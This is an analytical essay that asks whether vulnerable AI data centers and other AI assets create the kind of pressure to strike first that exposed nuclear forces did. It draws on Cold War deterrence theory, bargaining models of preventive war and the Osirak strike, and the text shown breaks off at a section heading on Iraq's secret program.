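# Do vulnerable AI data centers create pressure to strike first? Comparing compute and research assets with nuclear forces

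## Why vulnerable nuclear forces create pressure to fire first

Use-it-or-lose-it pressure is the incentive to use a weapon or other asset now because an enemy may destroy it, or make it useless, if its owner waits. The idea comes from nuclear strategy. In the 1950s, American analysts worried that a state with exposed bombers and missiles would launch them in a crisis rather than lose them on the ground, and that its opponent, knowing this, would hurry to attack first. People now have a similar worry about artificial intelligence. The most capable AI systems depend on very large data centers in known locations, which a missile or a saboteur could wreck. If governments come to believe that national power depends on these data centers, does their vulnerability push states to strike first, as the vulnerability of missiles was supposed to?

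Under most conditions, the vulnerability of most AI assets does not create pressure to strike first. An owner who fears losing a data center gains nothing by rushing to use it, because it cannot be fired at an enemy. Most of its value lies in work it has yet to do, and losing it may delay the owner without making the owner less safe. The pressure arises in narrower circumstances, when an AI program produces something that its owner can release like a weapon and that loses value with waiting, or when a state fears that a rival's AI will soon be able to disarm its nuclear forces.

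A related motive for striking first is to wreck a rival's AI program before it matures. Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) take that danger seriously in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. Karl Mueller, one of the contributors, points out that the danger depends on what leaders believe. Even if an AI-enabled disarming strike is technically infeasible, fear that a rival is close to achieving one could lead to an attack.

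*Compute* means the specialised chips that developers use to train and run AI models, along with the data centers that power and connect those chips. *Model weights* are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who holds them can copy them as a file, but needs compute to run them. *Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, has no agreed definition, though most writers mean a system that performs a wide range of important tasks at or above human level, with some autonomy. An *intelligence explosion* is a hypothesised period in which AI systems speed up AI research, producing better systems that speed it up further. The state that emerged from one in the lead might hold a *decisive strategic advantage*, a superiority so large that rivals could no longer resist it.

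### Bombers on the runway

In the 1950s the American nuclear deterrent consisted mainly of Strategic Air Command bombers, and it looked overwhelming. Many statesmen and commentators thought general war had become close to impossible because both superpowers knew that each could devastate the other.

Albert Wohlstetter disputed this in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958). Wohlstetter was an analyst at RAND, a research organisation that did much of its early work for the US Air Force. He argued that a state deters with the force it would have left after a surprise attack, which may be far smaller than its peacetime force. A state can therefore have a large capability to strike first but almost no capability to strike back after being attacked.

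The bombers were vulnerable because they spent most of their time on a modest number of airfields. They flew on average 31 hours a month, about four percent of the time, and that figure included planes without bombs aboard. A squadron of heavy bombers with its tanker aircraft cost perhaps half a billion dollars over five years, and an intercontinental missile costing perhaps sixteen million could destroy it if nothing protected it. Even after allowing for missiles that failed or missed, Wohlstetter put the cost ratio at ten to one or better in the attacker's favour. One journalist had written that ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers would be enough to deter a Soviet Union with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter replied that a bomber in that force, even at a separate site and in a very strong shelter, would have about one chance in a million of surviving the attack aimed at it.

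Surviving an attack was only one of six things a retaliatory force had to do. It also had to run safely and affordably in peacetime, receive the order to retaliate, reach enemy territory with enough fuel, get through the air defenses, and destroy targets that the enemy might have sheltered. A system that did one of these easily could fail at another, so a force can be vulnerable even if the enemy can't reach any of its weapons. Submarines hide well, for example, but an enemy can jam long-distance communications or destroy the centers that send the orders.

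Bases near the Soviet Union were the most vulnerable. Wohlstetter estimated that Soviet forces could deliver 50 to 100 times as much explosive yield on nearby bases as at intercontinental range. For this reason, the Air Force had decided early in the decade to pull many bombers back to the United States. Yet Washington was now arranging to place Thor and Jupiter missiles in Europe. They used liquid oxygen, which crews could not keep in the missile for long, and according to press reports the planned sites had no bomb-resistant shelters. The missiles would probably be destroyed before they could retaliate. But they could do great damage in a surprise attack on poorly protected Soviet forces, and a Soviet planner might reasonably conclude that this was their purpose. Wohlstetter thought such a force was more likely to provoke a general war than to deter one.

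The pressure to fire first would be greatest if each superpower could destroy the other's retaliatory forces, and its society, with the opening blow. Wohlstetter compared this situation to a gun duel in a Western. Even if neither side wanted to fight, delay would be extraordinarily risky, because each could reasonably hope to survive only by shooting first.

### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

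The economist Thomas Schelling (1958) asked in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* whether two rational opponents who understand each other's predicament could still make each other increasingly afraid of attack. The paper became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980). The chapter opens with a householder who takes a gun downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, or may think the householder expects the burglar to shoot, and so on. Either may fire first because he fears the other will shoot in self-defence.

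Schelling found that between calculating players, a small temptation on each side to strike first does not grow with each added level of suspicion, or at least not in the way intuition suggests. The first attempt at a model assigned a separate probability to each level (the other side prefers to attack, the other side thinks we prefer to attack, and so on). It failed because nothing in the model determines the later probabilities, so each is just another guess.

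Schelling's second attempt was a game in which each side values peace at 1, a successful surprise attack at 0.5, a simultaneous attack at 0 and suffering a surprise attack at −0.5. He then added a known probability that each side will attack when it should not, whether through irrationality, misreading the situation or accident. If that probability is 0.2 on each side, holding back is worth 0.64 and attacking 0.4, so both hold back. If it is 0.8 on each side, holding back is worth 0.04 and attacking 0.1, so both attack. The switch comes at 0.5, with no gradual spiral. Below that point, each player has already accounted for the basic danger and can see that the other has too, so neither has anything further to fear. If the probability is above 0.5 for even one player, war is certain.

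Fear can spiral between two sides only if something that rises with one side's fear also frightens the other. Nervousness can have this effect, as when the burglar sees the householder's hand shake, grows more frightened, and frightens the householder in turn. For governments, Schelling described a less psychological mechanism based on warning systems. A warning system can mistake an attacking plane for a seagull or a seagull for an attacking plane, and for a given budget, any rule that reduces one error increases the other. A government that grows more afraid of a surprise attack will tell its officers to act on weaker evidence, which makes it more likely to attack on a false alarm. Its opponent is then in greater danger and has reason to loosen its own rule. Each adjustment is sensible taken alone, but together they leave both sides worse off than if neither had made them.

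Schelling concluded from this that measures against surprise attack should protect weapons before people, because the temptation to strike first comes from the chance of destroying the other side's retaliatory force. This conclusion fits awkwardly with ordinary disarmament. Two hundred safe bombers may be worth as much as two thousand with a ten percent chance of survival. A weapon that can hurt people but cannot damage the enemy's striking force gives its owner no reason to strike first.

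### The threshold for striking first

The decision rule in its simplest form comes from another RAND economist, Daniel Ellsberg. Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, gave a government two options, to strike or to wait. Let N be the value it places on there being no war, F the value of striking first, and S the value of being struck first. (These are utilities, numbers that reflect which gambles the decision-maker would accept.) Let p be the probability, in the government's own estimate, that the enemy will attack if it waits. Waiting is then worth (1 − p)N + pS on average, and striking is worth F. Striking becomes the better choice when p exceeds

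p* = (N − F) / (N − S)

Ellsberg called this threshold the "critical risk". If N = 0, F = −60 and S = −100, then p* is 0.60, and a government that puts the chance of an enemy attack above 60 percent would judge itself better off attacking. If that government makes its forces survivable, being struck first is still terrible, but it keeps the means to blunt follow-up attacks and to bargain for an end to the war. S then rises to −65, and the threshold rises to about 0.92. These numbers, and those in the table, are invented, but they show whether each change raises or lowers the threshold.

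| Situation of the state deciding | N | F | S | p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forces on both sides exposed | 0 | −60 | −100 | 0.60 |
| Its own forces survivable | 0 | −60 | −65 | 0.92 |
| The enemy's forces survivable | 0 | −95 | −100 | 0.95 |
| The enemy adds exposed missiles nearby | 0 | −60 | −150 | 0.40 |
| It expects peace to go badly | −40 | −60 | −100 | 0.33 |

(Schelling's payoffs, put into this rule, give a threshold of 0.33 instead of 0.5. The reason is that Schelling scores a simultaneous attack separately, while Ellsberg credits the striker with F whatever the enemy was about to do.)

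Ellsberg paid most attention to the third and fourth rows. If the United States replaced exposed weapons with submarines and hardened missiles, a Soviet first strike would gain little, and Soviet leaders would hold back unless they were nearly sure an American attack was coming. Unprotected missiles in Europe would lower that threshold. They would hardly reduce what the Soviet Union could achieve by striking first, because it could destroy them, but they would greatly increase the damage it suffered if it waited and the Americans struck. The same missiles would also make an American first strike more rewarding, which would give Soviet leaders more reason to expect one and so raise their estimate of p. With p rising and the threshold falling, the added missiles would weaken deterrence.

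The last row illustrates a distinction that is important for AI. A *preemptive attack* is launched because the attacker believes the other side is about to strike. A *preventive attack* is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, even though the attacker doesn't expect the rival to strike soon. In Ellsberg's terms, preemption depends on p and prevention on N. A government that expects its position to decay year by year places a lower value on continued peace, and if N falls below F (to −70, say, against −60), it prefers to strike even when p is zero. Making its own forces survivable removes this motive only if it also changes how the government sees its future. The certainty of retaliation by the intended victim does help, because it lowers F. Strictly speaking, use-it-or-lose-it pressure is a motive for preemption and acts on the *owner* of a vulnerable asset, while the preventive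 motive acts on the owner's rival.

Later work at RAND turned such comparisons into an index for judging whole arsenals. *First-strike stability* is a condition in which neither side, even in a crisis, expects to do much better by attacking first than by waiting. RAND's *First-Strike Stability* describes it in terms of what each superpower believes about the other's motives. *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988) weighs what a side would lose by striking first against what it would lose by waiting. When N is zero, p* is the ratio of F to S, so the two approaches are closely related. Kent and colleagues judged that the American and Soviet forces of the time showed no undue instability. They also found that cutting the number of weapons would, by itself, do little for stability and might harm it, because the types of weapon and the way states base them matter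 more than the totals.

Kent and Thaler (1990), in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, concluded that a nationwide missile defence built in competition with the other side's missiles would generally erode stability. This may be because an imperfect defence copes better with retaliation from a damaged force than with a full first strike, so it helps the side that strikes first more than the side that waits.

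### What the pressure requires

In the nuclear case, four conditions must hold together to create a temptation to strike. A target's value and vulnerability are not enough on their own.

For this pressure to exist, the owner must be able to use the vulnerable weapon before the attack hits. An intercontinental missile gives about half an hour's warning, and Kroenig (2018), in *The Case for the US ICBM Force*, describes how the United States has for decades kept the option of launching its silo-based missiles within that time if it detects an incoming attack. Bomber crews can take off, fly out of danger and return to base if no order comes, which saves the aircraft without starting a war. Missiles don't allow this because they can't be reliably recalled after launch.

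For vulnerability to create pressure to fire first, using the threatened asset must also have an effect immediately, or at least within the crisis. A warhead does its damage on arrival, but an asset that takes a year to produce results cannot change the outcome of an attack expected tonight, however intensively its owner uses it in the minutes left.

The pressure to fire first also depends on whether the owner can replace what it loses. A state that loses its missiles in the first hour of a nuclear war will not build new ones before the war ends. If an owner can rebuild the asset in time, or has a copy somewhere safe, the loss is bearable, and *riding out an attack* (absorbing a strike and keeping enough capacity to respond or rebuild afterwards) becomes a reasonable plan.

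The most important condition is the fourth, that firing must reduce the damage the owner will suffer. A missile aimed at enemy silos may destroy warheads that would otherwise arrive. If a missile would only kill people in the enemy's cities, its owner may want revenge but has no protective reason to hurry, which is why Schelling regarded such weapons as defensive. Without the fourth condition, F is no better than S, however exposed the asset may be. The threshold is then 1 or higher, and even a government that is sure of an attack does no better by going first.

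### How strong is the pressure in practice?

History gives some reason to doubt that fear of being struck first readily starts wars. In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter examined the interstate wars since 1816 and found three that had begun mainly because the attacker feared an imminent attack: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950, and Israel's attack on its neighbours in 1967. If this fear caused war as readily as the gun duel implies, there should be many more. Governments hold back partly for political reasons, since one that fires first takes the blame and may lose its allies.

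This is good evidence against the idea that tense crises routinely lead to preemption, but weaker evidence about nuclear forces. In most of those wars no opening blow could have disarmed the other side in an hour, so the gap between F and S was small. The nuclear powers also spent enormous sums on submarines, silos and warning networks to avoid Wohlstetter's duel. The absence of nuclear preemption could mean that the pressure was never strong or that those measures worked, and the record does not settle which. And although only three wars began with preemption, the first was so large that the low count is little reassurance.

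The political scientist Matthew Kroenig challenges the logic more directly. Kroenig and Massa (2021), in *Are Dual-Capable Weapon Systems Destabilizing?*, call "use it or lose it" a false dilemma, because leaders rarely if ever have to choose between launching their weapons and suffering a disarming attack. A frightened government can also wait, disperse its forces or look for a way out of the crisis. More fundamentally, firing vulnerable weapons at a state that can retaliate provokes the nuclear attack the leader feared, which is worse than losing the arsenal. Kroenig and Massa add that in the Cold War, the 1991 Gulf War and the rivalry between India and Pakistan, nuclear powers used or threatened systems with both nuclear and conventional roles, and no leader responded with nuclear escalation.

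Kroenig also argues that assets such as silos can make a first strike harder, even if each one is exposed, because there are so many of them. With its land-based missiles in place, an enemy hoping to disarm the United States would have to hit at least 455 sites, including 450 silos that would take about 900 warheads. Without those missiles, the enemy would have to hit only five bomber and submarine bases, which ten warheads could cover.

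On the other side of the debate, Caitlin Talmadge, whom Kroenig and Massa quote, argues that leaders might come to see limited nuclear use as their "least bad option". A government that is losing a conventional war, and watching its nuclear force shrink under conventional attack, might fire a few weapons to shock the enemy into stopping, without expecting to disarm it. That danger is real, but such a strike is meant to coerce, unlike the damage-limiting strike that Ellsberg's rule describes.

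Kroenig's objection departs less from the older theory than it first appears. His claim that a launch against a state with assured retaliation is self-defeating means that F is about as bad as S, or worse. Wohlstetter and Ellsberg would have agreed, and they wanted to bring that situation about. Kroenig differs from them on how often states are not in that situation, or their leaders believe they are not.

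False alarms are harder to dismiss. William Perry, a former US defense secretary, and other critics of silo-based missiles fear that a president could see a mistaken warning, believe the war has already begun, and have only minutes to launch. A threshold of 0.92 offers little protection when a leader is certain of an attack because of a faulty sensor. Ellsberg therefore set a stricter ideal, in which forces are arranged so that striking first is no better than being struck, and a government would choose to wait even if it were sure the enemy was about to attack.

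## How a data center differs from a missile

A missile in a silo can meet all four conditions for pressure to fire first. An AI program, by contrast, is a collection of assets that an enemy would have to attack in different ways. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, deals separately with compute, model weights and "algorithmic secrets", the unpublished methods that make training work better. Karl Mueller's chapter in Kreps and colleagues adds researchers, chip factories and power supplies to the list of possible targets.

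The table compares five of these assets. The last column gives the most an owner could do with each one if it expected an attack soon.

| Asset | Can the owner launch it at an enemy? | Copy it? | Move it? | Rebuild it? | "Using it" before an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centers | No | No | Chips, with effort; buildings and power supply, no | Yes, over months or years | Hurry a training run |
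| Model weights | Not like a missile, though some models can help with cyberattacks | Yes | Yes, as a file | Only by training again, if every copy is gone | Copy them elsewhere, or put the model to work |
| Algorithmic knowledge | No | Yes | Yes | Mostly, from people and notes | Write it down and share it |
| Researchers | No | No | Yes, quickly | Slowly, by training new ones | Send them somewhere safer |
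| Chip factories | No | No | No | Over several years | Stockpile chips |

### What an attack would destroy

Of the AI assets, data centers are the most like missile silos, because they are expensive and stay in one place. Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College, writing for the Modern War Institute in 2026, describe planned campuses of 11 gigawatts in Texas and 7.2 gigawatts in Montana. Such sites also depend on local power, water and data links, so an attacker can shut one down without hitting the building. More than ten thousand data centers operate worldwide, but most are poor substitutes for an AI campus, so an owner whose campus was destroyed would need another one or face a long wait. A rack of AI chips can draw over a hundred kilowatts, compared with five to fifteen for a rack of ordinary processors, and converting many older buildings would take an impractical amount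 of work.

Model weights are much harder to destroy than a data center, since an attacker has to find every copy. A backup in a vault preserves the results of months of training. Vogt and Kollars estimate that running a finished model takes about half the power of a training facility. A state that still had its weights and some of its compute could keep using its best model while it rebuilt the capacity to train a better one.

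*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the fact that people can copy weights. It argues that AI programs are opaque because weights are easy to compress, steal or retrain, and that this opacity, together with a possibly irreversible advantage from deploying AI weapons first, creates a "digital first-strike" incentive. The point about irreversible advantage is stronger than the one about opacity. Opacity mostly discourages attacks on weights, because the attacker can't tell whether a copy has survived. An irreversible advantage would create pressure to strike first, but only for a state that already has an AI weapon ready to use, not for one whose model is still half-trained in a vulnerable data center.

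Algorithmic knowledge is even harder to destroy, because it exists in many people's heads and documents. Its owner has more to fear from theft, which shortens the owner's lead. A rival that plans to steal the knowledge has a reason not to bomb the data centers used to develop it. Mueller suggests that China might follow a "fast follower" strategy, letting American companies reach AGI first and expecting to put it to better use. China would then prioritize espionage, and sabotage would slow the work it hoped to copy.

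Researchers are the easiest asset for an enemy to kill or frighten and for the owner to move. Like bombers sent into the air, evacuated researchers can come back if nothing happens. Evacuation itself harms no one, but it carries some risk because an opponent who noticed it might take it as a sign that war was coming.

Chip factories might take the longest to replace, because they take years to build and depend on machines that very few companies make. Losing them would also take the longest to have an effect, because chips already installed would keep working. If both rivals buy from the same factory, destroying it delays both of them.

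### What "using it" could mean

A government that expects an attack on its largest data center within a week would gain little by hurrying a training run, since a large run takes weeks or months and an unfinished model offers no protection. With a longer warning, perhaps a year of rising tension, the government might skip safety tests to finish a system sooner. That is a real danger, and Miles Brundage, also in Kreps and colleagues, argues that competition already leads AI companies to cut corners on safety and security. But it is pressure to build faster, which is different from pressure to attack.

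The government could also try to use the AI it already has to develop weapons, but for most weapons this takes too long. As the political scientist James Fearon points out in the same collection, even an idea from a very capable AI must go through engineering, production and training before it can be used on a battlefield. Cyber weapons are an exception, because software can go from design to use without a factory.

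Copying the weights to a safer place is quick and sensible, and it reduces the loss without harming the enemy.

A government could still attack its rival with other forces, such as missiles, aircraft or hackers, to stop an expected attack on its data centers. Data centers could therefore create pressure to strike first even though they are not weapons. That pressure would depend on how much the strike would save.

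### A threshold for protecting compute

Ellsberg's rule can answer this with a small change. Let W be the cost of war to the government, leaving aside its compute. Let L be the further loss from having its compute hit, and f the share of L that it averts by striking first. If peace is worth zero, waiting and being attacked costs W + L, while striking first costs W + (1 − f)L. Striking becomes the better choice when the probability of an enemy attack exceeds

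p* = [W + (1 − f)L] / (W + L)

The numbers below are invented, like Ellsberg's.

| Situation | W | L | f | p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute matters much less than war | 100 | 20 | 0.5 | 0.92 |
| Compute is vital, and striking first saves half of it | 100 | 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| Compute is vital, and striking first saves nearly all of it | 100 | 1,000 | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| Compute is vital, but striking first saves little of it | 100 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.91 |
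| As in the third row, but the war would be nuclear | 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.9 | 0.92 |

In the third row, the pressure to strike first returns in full. A government that put the chance of an attack at only one in five would do better to strike, even though nothing in its data centers can hurt anyone. This happens only when both L and f are high. As L grows, the threshold falls towards 1 − f but never goes below it. If striking first saves a tenth of the loss, the threshold stays above 0.9 however highly a government values its compute.

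The formula assumes that war follows whether the government strikes first or waits and is attacked. If the rival is planning only a quiet act of sabotage, a government that waits loses only L, while striking first starts a war that would not otherwise happen. The threshold is then [W + (1 − f)L] / L. In the first row this is 5.5, and since a probability cannot exceed 1, striking first is never the better choice. In the second row the threshold rises from 0.55 to 0.60.

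### Why striking first would save little

Destroying an enemy's data center, unlike destroying a missile silo, leaves the enemy with every missile, drone, hacker and agent it could use to attack in return. The strike therefore does almost nothing to protect the attacker's own compute, and it gives the enemy a reason to retaliate in kind. If the retaliation is worse than the attack the strike was meant to prevent, f is negative and the threshold is above 1.

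To raise f, a government would have to destroy the rival's means of attack. Mueller's list of these in Kreps and colleagues includes long-range missiles, cyberattacks, sabotage and assassination. An air raid cannot prevent sabotage by an insider who already works in the building. Suppose a rival has four independent ways to wreck a data center, each with an even chance of success. The chance that at least one works is about 94 percent. If a first strike destroys all the rival's missiles, the other three ways remain and the chance falls only to about 88 percent, so f is roughly 0.07.

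Mueller similarly argues that an AI program has so many points of attack that protecting only some of them may be worth little, since the enemy can attack the others. This is also a reason for the defending government not to expect much from striking first.

A high value of f is possible in special cases. The rival might depend on a few launchers in known places and have no hackers or agents able to replace them, or the first striker might be able to disable nearly everything at once. Against a major power, though, an attack that broad would be a general war, and W would rise along with f, as in the last row of the table.

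### When lost time becomes lost security

The loss L is mostly lost time. How much that time matters depends on the owner's lead over its nearest rival and on what happens to the rival:

new lead = old lead − own delay + rival's delay

Take a state that is nine months ahead. An attack that costs it 24 months leaves it 15 months behind. If the rival also loses 24 months, the state is still nine months ahead, and if the rival loses 12, the state is three months behind. (The actual delay from an attack is uncertain. Barnett and Scher list the time needed to make chips or build an AI data center among their open research questions.)

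A state whose data center is attacked can still retaliate, because its missiles are kept elsewhere and the rival's data centers will still be there a week later. It can therefore delay the rival's AI work by as much as its own was delayed, without striking first. An attack on the bombers Wohlstetter studied would have removed this option, because the bombers were themselves the means of retaliation.

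Retaliation in kind may still fail as a deterrent. Mueller observes that a state losing the race might gladly sacrifice some of its AI assets to destroy more valuable ones belonging to its opponent. If the leader has more compute to lose and suffers the longer delay, the exchange narrows the gap, which is what the weaker side wanted. He therefore thinks a leader has to threaten something worse than damage to the attacker's AI sector.

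Being 15 months behind becomes a security problem if the rival can use its lead to gain lasting dominance before the gap closes. Fearon's chapter in Kreps and colleagues gives reasons to doubt this, at least against a country with a well-arranged nuclear force. The state with AGI would have to find and destroy every weapon in an attack it could never rehearse, while the defender used decoys, moved its launchers unpredictably and cut its command systems off from outside networks. Even a nearly perfect missile shield would not stop a bomb that arrived by cargo ship or underwater drone. Fearon concludes that nuclear powers would still be able to destroy each other, so AGI would give its owner only limited power to coerce them.

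He concedes that AGI could help a state seize territory that its nuclear-armed opponent considers less than vital, and he uses a Chinese attack on Taiwan as an example of how better targeting could matter. A state without nuclear weapons also lacks the protection his argument relies on. Because of lost time, such a state could lose its independence, or a great power could lose an ally, without anyone coming to dominate the world. L would then fall between the table's values of 20 and 1,000.

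### Power that has not arrived yet

Most of a data center's value lies in what it will produce, so its clearest link to war is through a rival's fear of the future. The theory of preventive war covers this kind of fear. War destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so there should be some agreement that both prefer to fighting. One reason they may fail to reach it is a *commitment problem*: a state that expects to be stronger later cannot bind itself to keep today's bargain.

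*Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon 1996) models two states dividing territory that is itself a source of strength. One state repeatedly demands territory, and the other either gives way or fights. The territory each side holds in one round sets its odds of winning a war in the next. Fearon found that if small changes in territory produce small changes in those odds, the second state gives way instead of fighting before it becomes too weak. The first state takes territory gradually, keeping each demand too small to be worth a war.

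This fails if a small concession sharply changes the odds of winning. Suppose a river runs halfway between two capitals, and an army that holds any land on the far bank can easily conquer the rest. A state that gives up the first strip on its side of the river in effect gives up everything, because its opponent can't credibly promise to stop there. It may therefore prefer to fight while the river still protects it.

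Compute resembles territory in this respect, because an owner's current share of chips affects its future power. If each new data center adds only a little to that power, a rival has time to bargain or catch up. An intelligence explosion would be more like the river. The rival might tolerate years of steady progress and then reject the last step, even if that step looked small from outside.

Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) showed that preventive war, preemptive war and fights over sources of power all depend on the same mechanism, a shift in power too large for any credible bargain to offset. Let d be the fraction of the stakes that war destroys. Between patient states, bargaining is sure to fail when the rising side's probability of winning is about to increase by more than d / (1 − d). If war destroys a fifth of the stakes, the threshold is 25 percentage points. Powell also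 found that Fearon's jump must be about as large as this threshold when war destroys a fixed share of the stakes, so an ordinary river would rarely be enough.

For preemption, the same threshold applies to the gap between a state's odds of winning if it attacks first and its odds if it is attacked first. Exposed missiles make that gap wide, but exposed data centers hardly affect it because they won't decide a war fought this month. They can still contribute to a large shift in power over several years. A vulnerable data center can therefore satisfy Powell's condition for preventive war while falling far short of his condition for preemption.

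The formula also implies that nuclear weapons can remove the preventive motive. If war would destroy half the stakes or more, the shift would have to exceed 100 percentage points to justify a preventive attack, which is impossible. Leaders of a nuclear power who understood this would attack a rival's AI program only if they expected the fighting to stay limited.

A rising state could try to remove a rival's motive to strike first by limiting its own future strength. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux, 2011) asks why rising states don't always do this, given that states have created demilitarized zones and abandoned weapons programs to avoid being attacked. For AI, one difficulty is that a promise of restraint would have to hold in a very different world from the one in which the state made it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States could persuade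 other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. A penalty for breaking the promise that looks large today may look trivial to a country that AI has made many times richer. The leaders who made the promise may be gone, or may change their minds once dominance is within reach. An aggressive government could also behave well only until it had the advantage.

Patell and Guest are more hopeful about realistic cases than about this worst one. A foreign government may doubt that decisive AI advantages are possible, that the United States is about to get one, or that it would use one to destroy other states. Less reassurance is then needed, only enough to keep that government from going to war.

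### How likely is a preventive attack on an AI program?

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025), is the most direct treatment of this question. They set out the variables that make preventive attacks more or less likely and applied them to three scenarios. They judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms, but found that a state would be relatively more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one.

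The revised version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reached the same conclusions. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, an issue of his newsletter on AI research, quotes its four main variables:

- what kind of shift in the balance of power leaders expect
- how well the available means of prevention would work
- what those means would cost
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable

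Vulnerable data centers mainly affect the second and third conditions, by making an attack more effective and easier to carry out. They don't create the first or the fourth. A government that expects AI to spread slowly through the economy and the armed forces has little reason to bomb a data center, however easy it would be, because it expects to have time to catch up. The danger is greatest when leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be fast and the first state's lead to last. The study's remedy is to build dispersed, hardened and duplicate data centers, so that progress does not depend on a few sites.

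The finding about monopolies reverses the usual picture, in which a desperate laggard attacks the leader. This may be because a state with AGI already knows what the technology can do, while a state without it would have to start a war based on a forecast. AGI might also make the attack easier. If these explanations are right, the second-place country's data centers could be the most in danger.

Patell and Guest place Burdette and his co-authors at the low end of the range of opinion on this risk, and Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, who expect states to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance, at the high end. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) explains how both could be right at different times. For now, policymakers without direct experience of superintelligence may dismiss it as science fiction, and China and the United States deter each other with nuclear weapons.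 But the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might do so again if it saw a rival's AI systems going through an intelligence explosion. Disbelief may therefore be keeping the peace, and it could disappear quickly, so an estimate made while most leaders are sceptical is a poor guide to what they would do after a clear demonstration.

### A target that cannot shoot back

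The features that reduce the owner's pressure to strike first can also make an attack less risky. If an attack on a missile silo fails, the surviving missile may be launched at the attacker within minutes, whereas a data center that survives only continues computing.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for the nuclear case that makes the difference easy to see. Let π be the probability that a first strike disarms the enemy, D the damage from retaliation if it does not, and I a cost that the attacker pays either way. The strike is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds

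V* = [I + (1 − π)D] / π

With I = 10, D = 100 and an even chance of success, the prize must be worth more than 120. The paper contrasts this with a race to deploy AGI, where the state that goes first faces no second strike, so the expected damage from a catastrophe does not deter it. The formula can also describe an attack on a data center. If nobody retaliates, the term with D disappears and the required prize falls to 20.

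An attack on a data center leaves the victim's armed forces intact, so the victim may retaliate. In a chapter in Kreps and colleagues, Mueller argues that nuclear arsenals probably do much to discourage large strikes on American or Chinese AI infrastructure, and that no state could bomb American data centers anonymously. He is concerned about smaller attacks, because the victim is unlikely to respond with nuclear weapons below some uncertain level of violence and may not be able to prove who caused a failed cooling system or a corrupted training run. Some of these methods also cost very little, and Mueller notes that there is little reason not to try a cheap attack, even if it will probably fail. Each small attack may do little damage, but an attacker who expects no retaliation can keep making them, and one that goes further than intended could start the larger war that both sides had avoided.

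## Osirak and Iran's enrichment plants: attacks on research that could not be fired

A nuclear program that has not yet produced a weapon is a closer parallel to an AI data center than a missile is. The program's owner cannot fire it at anyone, and most of its value lies in the future. Israel bombed such a program in Iraq in 1981, and Israel and the United States bombed Iran's in 2025 and again in 2026. Neither Iraq nor Iran had a bomb, so neither could have launched a nuclear first strike. But the two cases show whether a government that expects to lose such a program attacks with its other forces to protect it, and what else it tries.

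### What the Osirak reactor could do

In 1975 France agreed to supply Iraq with a 70-megawatt research reactor and a smaller one. The two reactors, near Baghdad, became known as Osirak. Iraq had wanted a different design that could have made enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year. Dan Reiter, who made the count of preemptive wars since 1816, writes in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005) that the reactor France supplied instead was a poor source of plutonium, because reactors of this type have few spare neutrons to turn uranium into plutonium.

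Estimates of how much plutonium Osirak could produce varied widely. The highest came from Jeremy Tamsett, who defended the Israeli attack in a 2004 article. The last column divides five kilograms, the amount in a very sophisticated bomb, by each estimate. Iraq might have needed more plutonium per bomb, because it may not have been able to build such a sophisticated design.

| Estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
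|---|---|---|
| CIA | 1 kg | 5 years |
| Iraqi scientists | 2 kg | 2.5 years |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Israel | 8 kg | 7 to 8 months |
| Tamsett | 25 kg | 10 weeks |

These figures leave out the difficulty of cheating. French technicians worked at the reactor continuously, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, visited as often as every two weeks. To make plutonium for one bomb, Iraq would have had to move highly radioactive uranium rods in or out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times. This would also have used up extra fuel from France, and Reiter concludes that France would probably have noticed and stopped the supply. Some critics at the time thought Iraq could have evaded the inspectors, for example by blacking out the cameras on the pretext of war.

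### The attack, and what Iraq did before it

Iraq had plenty of warning. In April 1979 intruders at a French factory blew up the reactor's core three days before it was due to ship. According to Time's *Attack*, the explosion delayed delivery by two years, and the French suspected Israel's intelligence service. In June 1980 someone beat the head of Iraq's nuclear program to death in a Paris hotel. Iran, by then at war with Iraq, raided the reactor site later that year.

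Iraq could not move the reactor and did not attack Israel to protect it. After the Iranian raid, Iraq kept IAEA inspectors out for a few months, saying the building was unsafe. But some French technicians stayed, and the IAEA later accounted for all the fuel.

Israel's leaders disagreed about what bombing the reactor would achieve. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Strike at Osirak*, Defense Minister Ezer Weizman and opposition leader Shimon Peres feared that even a successful strike would only postpone the problem. Prime Minister Menachem Begin went ahead with the strike. On June 7, 1981, eight F-16s destroyed the larger reactor in under two minutes, before it had begun to operate.

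The strike did less damage than it appeared to. A CIA assessment, *The Iraqi Nuclear Program* (1983), records that it destroyed the reactor's containment vessel and control room, both above ground. Iraq later planned to salvage heat exchangers, pumps and generators from the wreck for a secret reactor. It also still had about 12 kilograms of bomb-grade uranium that France had sent as fuel in 1980.

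### Iraq's secret program

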